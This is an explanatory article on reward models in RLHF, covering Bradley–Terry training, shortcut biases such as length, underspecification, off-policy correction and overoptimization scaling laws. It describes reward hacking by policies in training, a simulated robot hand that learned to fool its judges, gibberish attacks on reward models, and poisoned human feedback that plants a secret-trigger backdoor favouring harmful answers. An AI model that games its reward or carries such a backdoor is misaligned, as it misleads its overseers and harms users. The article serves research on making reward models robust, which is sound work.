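# Adversarial attacks on reward models and their brittleness under distribution shift

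## What does a reward model do, and what counts as fooling one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how much people would like that answer. Developers use it in place of human judgment when training language models, because training requires ratings of far more answers than people could review. Training then shifts the language model toward answers that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

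A reward model's weak point is that it learns from a limited set of human comparisons. On other kinds of text its scores are extrapolations, and some of them are badly wrong. Distribution shift is a difference between the text a model trained on and the text it later has to handle. An adversarial attack on a reward model is a deliberate search for bad answers that score well. The same answers can also turn up without an attacker, because training a language model to raise a score is also a search for whatever raises it.

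OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in stages. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used it to steer the style of short passages and to summarize text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained models whose summaries people preferred to the human-written ones in the dataset. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the method to general instructions, producing InstructGPT. In mathematics and programming, developers have since moved largely to rewards based on results a program can check, such as a correct final answer or a passed test. They still use reward models trained on human preferences where no such check exists. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas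 et al., 2026) gives clinical counseling and creative writing as examples.

### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from a language model already trained on example answers written by people, called the SFT (supervised fine-tuning) model. The model produces several answers to each prompt, and a person ranks them, which is easier than scoring them. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

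The rule that turns these pairs into a scorer is the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For each labeled pair, training lowers the loss

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the answer the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. Suppose two answers score 5 and 3. The gap is 2, σ(2) is about 0.88, and the model predicts that a labeler will pick the first answer 88% of the time. If the labeler did pick it, the loss is 0.13 and training changes little. If the labeler picked the other, the loss is 2.13 and training pushes the two scores toward each other and past.

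This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt therefore changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the equivalent reward models as r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) is any number that depends on the prompt alone. So if an answer to one prompt scores 9 and an answer to another scores 3, that doesn't show that the first answer is better. Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

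The constant doesn't matter when choosing among answers to one prompt, but it does when choosing across prompts, for instance to keep the best 30% of a large dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* on answers that annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. From each score they subtracted the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt, which doesn't change the rankings within a prompt. The average helpfulness of the selected 30% fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models, including three trained only on pairs. The constants of those three evidently carried some information about quality, but the loss doesn't train for this, so it isn't guaranteed.

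### From a score to a trained policy

The simplest way to use a trained reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the SFT model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing any weights. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which is then called the policy. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers scoring better than expected become more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy.

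InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO). Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt (16 for Baldo and colleagues) and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This comparison cancels the constant C(x), so GRPO depends only on the reward differences that the Bradley–Terry loss determines. PPO lacks this property. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward models with identical preferences can produce different PPO updates.

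Left to itself, a policy can drift a long way in pursuit of score. The usual restraint is a penalty for departing from the SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues gave the policy the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)],

in which π(y|x) is the policy's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, π_SFT(y|x) is the SFT model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become 20 times as likely as it was before training costs about 3β, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy has moved. Best-of-n sampling moves the distribution of answers as well, by at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

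Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its output close to text the reward model saw in training. Only the second purpose matters for robustness, and the penalty only partly achieves it. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the labeled answers often come from models other than the SFT model, so staying near the SFT model need not mean staying near the reward model's training data. The penalty also doesn't correct errors in the scores, and it penalizes good and bad departures from the SFT model at the same rate.

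### When a reward model counts as fooled

To call a score wrong, one needs a right one to set against it. Let r*(x, y) stand for the true judgment of an answer, however someone obtains it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, count an attack as successful when it produces two answers to one prompt such that

r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂) while r*(x, y₁) < r*(x, y₂).

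An adversarial completion is an answer y₁ that someone has found or built to make the reward model rank it above another answer y₂, although the true judgment ranks y₂ higher.

Taken literally, the definition is loose because it also covers ordinary errors. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models trained on their choices predicted those choices with about 72% accuracy. An ordinary reward model therefore misranks more than a quarter of all pairs, including many on which people would also disagree. Bukharin and colleagues had the same problem with similar answers, for which the condition could hold by chance. Where they had numerical true scores, they added a stricter test. The reward model under attack must score y₁ above the SFT model's average answer, but y₁'s true score must be more than 1.96 standard deviations below the SFT model's average,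 which puts it among the worst answers that model would give.

The familiar adversarial example from image recognition is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier switch labels. The correct label stays the same, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat after someone alters a few pixels. Reward models have a close equivalent. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a failure as a meaning-preserving edit that reverses which of two answers scores higher, and the original label carries over there too. But an adversarial completion can be a wholly new answer with no existing label, so somebody has to judge it.

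Human annotators are the natural choice for judging whether an attack succeeded, but they are slow and expensive. A stronger language model is cheaper but may also be open to deception. The choice of judge can change the result considerably. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked one 70-billion-parameter reward model, human annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks, the language model DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%, and Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. They suspected that the adversarial answers were fooling the language-model judges too. Part of the gap may come from the procedure, since a language-model judge had to prefer the same answer in both orders of presentation. An attack success rate therefore depends as much on the judge as on the reward model, which makes rates from different judges hard to compare.

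A third source avoids the expense by using an artificial truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimized against the smaller models. The score treated as truth is called the gold reward, and the smaller model's score is the proxy reward. Since the gold model can score any answer at almost no cost, an experimenter can track how the two scores diverge throughout a run. The set-up is less realistic, however, because gold and proxy are networks of the same family and may share blind spots, and because it leaves out any mismatch between what labelers choose and what people actually want.

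Confirming that an attack fooled the reward model sometimes takes little judgment, for example when the model scores gibberish above a competent answer.

### Who does the fooling

The most common attacker is the policy in training, which needs access only to the score that training already gives each answer. It can fool the reward model without intending to. If a few of its answers happen to contain something the reward model overrates, those answers earn more reward, and the next version of the policy produces more of them. Gains that come from the scorer's errors rather than from better answers are usually called reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it as a shift of probability toward answers that the proxy rates highly but the true objective does not. In both of Baldo and colleagues' tasks, the reward model's score kept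 rising after quality on outside benchmarks had begun to fall. Gao and colleagues distinguish this from a policy manipulating the scorer on purpose, which they judged the models in their experiments too weak to do.

Reward models also filter training data and moderate outputs, as Bukharin and colleagues note, so people outside the developer's control may have reasons to want a high score. An attacker with a copy of the weights can compute directly which changes to a text would raise its score, but an attack is possible without them. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking language model using only the scores the target returned. Such an attacker needs to query the target many times, because random gibberish generally scores poorly. On the reward model they attacked, strings of random tokens averaged −3.4, against +17.5 for reference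 answers by GPT-5, and they found gibberish that beat the references only by searching for it.

An attacker who tampers with the training data can choose where to put errors in a reward model without touching the finished model, whereas the other two attackers must find errors that already exist. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) consider a dishonest annotator who writes some of the prompts and labels the answers to them, so that the reward model learns to favor harmful answers whenever a secret word appears. The annotator cannot write the answers, which come from a model, and has no control once reinforcement learning begins. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the attacker can only flip labels in a fixed dataset. The opportunity for poisoning is greatest when developers use public or uncurated comparisons,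 the case that *Best-of-Venom* (2024) warns about. It disappears when a program checks the answers because, as *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes, no outside preference labels then enter the pipeline.

### Why accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring the share of held-out comparisons it ranks correctly. That figure is an average over typical answers, whereas optimization selects for exceptional ones. Suppose one SFT answer in a thousand has a flaw that the reward model overrates so much that the answer outscores all others. About one test pair in 500 will contain such an answer, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice. Best-of-1,000 sampling will draw at least one such answer for 63% of prompts and select one every time it does. Reinforcement learning is worse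 because each update makes the flawed answers more common.

Experimental results match the arithmetic. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, changing only the random seeds. The 25 models' accuracy on held-out comparisons differed by about a percentage point or less. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time on both a summarization and a dialogue task. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold model for the others. Accuracy predicted the quality of the resulting policy, with a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under PPO, so it is useful for weeding out poor reward models. But policies from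 reward models of similar accuracy still differed widely. Accuracy tests can also fail to detect tampering. The poisoned reward models of Rando and Tramèr kept their accuracy on clean comparisons even when a tenth of the training data was corrupt.

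## Why do reward models err on text unlike their training data?

A reward model learns from comparisons between answers that an earlier model wrote, but the policy being trained soon writes different kinds of answers. The reward model can score these new answers wrongly for three reasons. First, it may have learned to reward a feature that accompanies quality in the comparisons, such as length, rather than quality itself. Second, several scoring rules may fit the comparisons equally well, so which one training finds is a matter of chance. Third, the network may be too limited to match people's preferences everywhere, so the rule that best fits the old answers fits the new ones poorly.

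### Features that stand in for quality

Suppose people judge an answer purely by the number of useful points it makes, and every answer in the training data spends 50 words on each point. Counting points and dividing the number of words by 50 then give every training answer the same score. So does any weighted average of the two, such as

r = 0.5 × points + 0.5 × (words / 50).

Under this rule, a 200-word answer that makes four points scores 2 + 2 = 4, and a padded 600-word answer that makes two points scores 1 + 6 = 7. People would choose the first, but the model predicts that 95% of them will choose the second. The rule makes no errors on the training data or on held-out data of the same kind because neither contains padded answers.

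Researchers call a feature that a model uses in this way a shortcut, or a spurious feature. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately added one to a dataset of human preferences about dialogue. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase opened 30% of both preferred and rejected answers. A standard reward model trained on the altered data ranked 59.2% of test pairs correctly, compared with 70.6% when neither the training nor the test data contained the phrase.

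### Length bias in 2023

Length is the best-studied shortcut. Researchers had noticed for years that RLHF makes answers longer, but mostly treated this as a side effect of PPO. Two studies from October 2023 traced it to the reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to general questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues with automatically generated preferences.

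| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward, among answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
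| Win rate over the SFT model, PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The preference data only slightly favored longer answers, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. To measure how much of PPO's reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token bands and compared the SFT model's answers with the trained policy's within each band. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained within bands.

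Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length and peaked at a target they had chosen. The resulting policies beat the SFT model about as often as the policies trained on human preferences did. Simulated annotators built on language models judged these contests, and they may favor long answers themselves. Such a preference can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers won just 48% of contests on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the length-only policy's. They suspect that the KL penalty kept the length-only policy from repeating itself and pushed it toward fuller description. Length can be a fair sign of an informative answer, so the finding is weaker evidence against longer answers than against the reward models, which improved little on a formula that ignores content.

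A small imbalance toward longer answers in the training data became a strong bias in the models, apparently because a minority of easy pairs set the pattern for the rest. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers in every training pair. The gap stayed near zero for most pairs. Where it was large, the models mostly favored the longer answer, including in the pairs they confidently got wrong.

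Balancing the data so that the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one had mixed results. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation with length but cut accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On RLCD, a correlation of 0.62 remained after balancing. Balancing worked on Stack, where the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons.

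Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, tried to keep a reward model from learning length as a shortcut. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model together with a 560-million-parameter one, combining their outputs to predict each preference. The small model had a higher learning rate, and random noise in its inputs hid much of the meaning but left length visible. Once the small model accounts for the effect of length, training pushes the large one less toward learning it. They discarded the small model after training. In their best-documented case, the policy's answers were 15% shorter than after standard PPO, though still 14% longer than the SFT model's. Human judges preferred the policy to standard PPO 57% of the time, counting ties as half. Shen and colleagues said that the method reduces length bias without necessarily eliminating it, and they tested it on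 only two datasets with a limited number of human ratings.

### What has happened to length bias since

Developers have since curated preference data to remove the preference for long answers, but some have overcorrected, and their models now penalize length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four near the top of a current benchmark and one older. For each problem in a set of school mathematics problems, they prepared a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong answer of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A model without length bias would rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with or without the padding. None of the five did. The older model favored the padded answers, while several of the newer ones penalized them and so sometimes scored a short wrong answer above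 a long correct one. Yang and colleagues likewise found that standard reward models for mathematics gave lower scores to longer correct solutions.

Correcting for length can also push the policy toward another shortcut. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against one of the newer reward models and subtracted a penalty for each token. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy where they started. A plausible reason is that hedging takes words and reward models tend to score it lower, so a policy penalized for length drops the hedges first. The experiment covers one policy and one reward model, with four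 runs per setting, but the loss of accuracy is large.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no statistic computed on a fixed set of answers can always show whether a correction to a reward model removed a bias, moved it to another feature or did harm, even if every answer's true score is known. The outcome depends partly on the model from which training starts. They constructed four starting models for which every fixed-data measurement is identical, but the same correction fully succeeds with only one of them. They recommend training a policy, or at least running best-of-n sampling, with both the original and the corrected reward, then comparing the quality and several other features of the answers. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough reported results to show that a bias was gone.

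Length is one of many such features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as others. Fein and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. They also took questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest and added a user's suggestion of a wrong one. The five models then scored the suggested answer above the right one 24% to 63% of the time.

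Some shortcuts are easier to remove than others. Fein and colleagues estimated a "length direction" inside each network by subtracting its average internal activation on concise answers from its average on padded ones. They then removed each answer's component along that direction before computing the score. This reduced the bias for length, and similar directions worked for hedging and for the position of an answer in a list. The method failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones. Yang and colleagues split the network's internal representation into two parts, computed the score from one, and trained the other to carry no information about preferences, so they didn't have to name the shortcuts in advance. The planted phrase lowered their model's accuracy by 1.7 points and the standard model's by 11.4.

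Optimization pushes features such as list format and length far beyond their levels in the training data. In the dialogue data of Eisenstein and colleagues, about 8% of preferred answers and about 8% of rejected ones were in list form, so list format had no visible link with preference. After RLHF, roughly half the answers were lists under three of the five reward models they compared. On a summarization task, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more from the source, and RLHF doubled both length and copying.

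### Equally accurate models that disagree

The weight of 0.5 on points in the invented example was arbitrary. With a weight of 0.9 on points and 0.1 on words, the padded answer scores 1.8 + 1.2 = 3 and the concise one still scores 4, so the model ranks them correctly. Both sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, so the data doesn't favor the better one. Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. Training reliably produces models that do well on familiar data, but their behavior on unfamiliar data varies from one run to the next.

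Eisenstein and colleagues traced the variation by training 25 reward models for each task and size. Each set came from five language models pretrained from scratch with different seeds, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each language model five times on the preference data. The models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. The smallest ranked 65.8% of held-out summary pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the largest ranked 71.4% correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

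A reward model's choice of the best of 16 summaries depended heavily on its pretraining run. Pairs of the smallest models picked the same summary 70% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 45% if they came from different runs, compared with 6% for random guessing. All the models were trained on the same comparisons, so much of the difference must come from what they learned in pretraining. Larger models agreed no more often, with rates of 57% within a pretraining run and 40% between runs at 3 billion parameters.

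These disagreements inflate the apparent benefit of optimization. When one of the largest reward models for summaries selected the best of 64 answers, it gave the selected answers an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a single random answer. Models from other pretraining runs gave the same selected answers an average of 2.35, so about a quarter of the improvement appeared only in the selecting model's scores. This gap grew from 0.15 points for the best of two answers to 0.53 for the best of 64.

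Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at regular intervals during RLHF and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings diverged further as training went on, fastest when the KL penalty was weak and when the two models came from different pretraining runs. The policy was moving toward answers for which the reward models' training comparisons provided little guidance.

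When reward models disagree, at least one must be wrong, but they can also all be wrong when they agree. Language models trained with several of the reward models developed a habit of writing lists, evidently because those reward models had extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Such shared errors limit the benefit of averaging several reward models.

### Why more comparisons may not help

More data, especially data containing padded answers or unusual lists, would seem to help with both problems, but the amount of data isn't the only limit. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited comparisons of the SFT model's answers may not yield the best reward model for the policy that training later produces.

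Another invented example shows why. Let the true value of an answer depend only on its length, with a peak at 300 words:

r* = −((words − 300) / 100)².

Answers of 100, 200, 400 and 500 words are then worth −4, −1, −1 and −4. Suppose the reward model can represent only straight lines, r = w × words / 100. If the SFT model writes almost only 100-word and 200-word answers, the longer one is always better by 3, and training finds w = 3, which fits perfectly. The policy learns to write longer answers and eventually produces 400 and 500 words. Here the longer answer is worse by 3, but the reward model still scores it 3 higher. It predicts that 95% of people will choose the 500-word answer, when 5% would. With a million more comparisons between 100-word and 200-word answers, training would still find w = 3. The best line for the new answers has w = −3, and no single line fits both ranges.

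Statisticians call this covariate shift with a misspecified model. Covariate shift means the inputs change while the rule people apply to them stays the same. A misspecified model is one that cannot represent that rule exactly.

Ackermann and colleagues put the argument in general terms. Write L_new(θ) for the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of answers from the current policy. Let θ_old be the parameters with the lowest average loss on pairs from the SFT model, and θ_new those with the lowest average loss on pairs from the current policy. As the number of old comparisons grows without limit, the loss of the trained reward model on old pairs approaches that of θ_old. But by definition

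L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new).

At the start of reinforcement learning, the policy is the SFT model, and its answers have the same distribution as the reward model's training data. As training changes the policy, its answers move away from that data, and a different reward model would generally score them more accurately. The policy then learns from inaccurate scores and generally ends up giving worse answers than it could have learned to give.

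The size of this effect depends on the network. If the network could represent people's preferences exactly, one set of parameters would be best for both policies and the inequality would become an equality. Ackermann and colleagues assume that it can't, which is surely true strictly speaking, but they don't measure how far off a large network is. With billions of parameters the gap may be small, and the shortage of unusual answers in a finite dataset may cause more of the errors.

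### Reweighting the old comparisons

The direct remedy is to have people compare answers from the new policy, which is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that the new policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

[π(y⁺|x) π(y⁻|x)] / [π_SFT(y⁺|x) π_SFT(y⁻|x)],

the probability that the current policy would write both answers divided by the probability that the SFT model would. The labels need no adjustment, because a person's choice between two given texts doesn't depend on which model wrote them. In theory the weighted average loss on the old pairs equals the ordinary average loss on new ones. The procedure is as follows.

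1. Train a reward model on the old comparisons in the usual way and run PPO against it for 100,000 samples.
2. Compute the weight of every old comparison under the resulting policy.
3. Train the reward model again on the same comparisons with the weighted loss.
4. Resume PPO from the current policy with the new reward model. Measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of from the SFT model, and reset the part of PPO that estimates expected reward.
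5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 if desired.

With such weights, a few comparisons can dominate the fit. Suppose pairs of long answers make up one in 1,000 old comparisons but nine in ten of what the new policy writes. Each of these pairs then gets a weight of 900, and in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons the fit depends almost entirely on about ten of them. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove shrinks as the dataset grows, but it is proportional to the largest weight. They therefore flattened the weights, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001, which removes most of the differences between them. A weight of a million becomes about 1.01, and a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely keeps about 90% of its influence.

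The method still improved the policies. Ackermann and colleagues used a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and measured the win rate, which is how often it scored the policy's answer above a reference answer. On summarization, two rounds of retraining raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.6% for a 1-billion-parameter policy, averaged over three runs, and from 64.9% to 79.8% for a 6.9-billion-parameter policy in a single run. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three points. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the results, the summarization win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

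A further experiment suggests that better scores explain only part of the gain. Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reward model and changed only the reference point of the KL penalty, measuring it from the latest policy so that the policy could move further from the SFT model. In a single run of the small summarization model, this raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement from the full method, which reached 71.7%. The corrected reward model adds the rest, roughly as expected with weights so close to 1. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but didn't match the full method.

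The correction also requires the SFT model's probability for every answer in the training data. A developer can compute these probabilities if the answers all came from a single known model. Many preference datasets contain answers from several models, and the method as it stands doesn't apply to those datasets.

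## How much quality is lost when a policy optimizes a flawed reward model?

Quality usually rises at first, because the reward model is right about most answers. It then falls while the reward model's score keeps climbing, which researchers call overoptimization. Gao and colleagues measured this by optimizing a policy against a proxy reward while tracking a gold reward that stood in for human judgment. Researchers still start from their formulas for the rise and fall.

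### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 pairs labeled by their 6-billion-parameter gold model. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty. To make the scores comparable, they shifted the scores so that the SFT model's average answer scored 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

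One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 answers described a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and the highest-scoring of 30,000 defined a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). Results for a single prompt are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

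Two coefficients are enough to describe each curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the SFT model. The average gold reward is then

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Roughly speaking, α is the gain per unit of distance and β is the rate at which that gain wears off. Both depend on the reward model and the method of optimization. (This β is a fitted coefficient and has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty.)

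Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several on their data, not by deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the result at n = 60,000 well. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be exactly right for very small movements, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes that flaw, but the resulting formula extrapolated much worse.

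Each formula has a peak, beyond which further optimization lowers the gold reward. For best-of-n sampling, the slope α − 2βd reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). The gold reward falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope α − β log d − β reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd.

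This example uses invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, where the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen answers give 90% of the best attainable gain, and 60,000 give less than that. The proxy score keeps rising throughout the table, so a developer who watches only that score has no reason to stop adding answers.

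The KL formula that Gao and colleagues treated as exact is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). If a model can give two answers, each with probability one half, the KL divergence from best-of-n sampling never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one. For prompts with short, predictable answers, d overstates how far the policy moves, so it is safer to read the law as a relationship between gold reward and n.

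### Size, data and method

Policies lost less quality when they were optimized against larger reward models. In the best-of-n experiments, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell as they grew. A modest fall in β makes the gold reward peak much higher and later, because β is in the exponent of the formula for the peak. With invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 0.90 after about 20 nats. Lowering β to 0.15 moves the peak to 1.55 after about 106 nats.

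More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 brought it only to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to reach the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that this conflicts with some of their other internal findings.

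They also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size and training data. They found only weak support for this. The later experiments in which reward models of similar accuracy produced very different policies are another reason not to rely on it.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit the proxy more, though they compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy. The larger policy started from better answers and so gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

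Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to reach the peak and to fall from it. Best-of-n sampling only chooses among answers that the SFT model already gives, so its KL divergence grows with log n. Each PPO step starts from the previous step's policy, and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The same KL divergence therefore corresponds to different amounts of optimization in the two methods. The two curves look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

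The KL penalty, which developers use to prevent this kind of damage, did little in these experiments. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, but gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same as without a penalty, so the effect was like early stopping. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

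### What a synthetic truth leaves out

This kind of experiment can't detect errors that the gold model and the proxy share. If both overrate confident answers, a policy that becomes more confident will score higher on both, even though people would judge its answers worse. When the policy has moved far from the SFT model, the gold model is also scoring unfamiliar text, so some of the measured decline could be the gold model's error.

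The set-up also cannot capture a gap between what labelers choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. This fooled the people judging it, and a gold model fitted to their choices would have made the same mistake. The set-up's labels are also unrealistically clean, because the answer with the higher gold score is always marked as preferred, whereas human labelers often disagree.

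The shape of the curves is therefore more reliable than any particular value of α or β. Gao and colleagues saw similar curves on a second task, answering questions with the help of web search. Later papers have adopted the set-up, including *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

### Goodhart's law

Overoptimization is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the claim that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which Gao and colleagues used to interpret their coefficients.

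Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone, to borrow an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets players who are on average better than random people but not as good as their height suggests. Suppose the proxy is X + Z, where X is the gold reward and Z is independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected gold reward of an answer whose proxy score is c is then

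E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction is the slope from regressing X on X + Z. Because the noise is independent of X, this slope is Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25, the fraction is 0.8, so an answer that the proxy scores 3 points above average has an expected gold reward 2.4 points above average.

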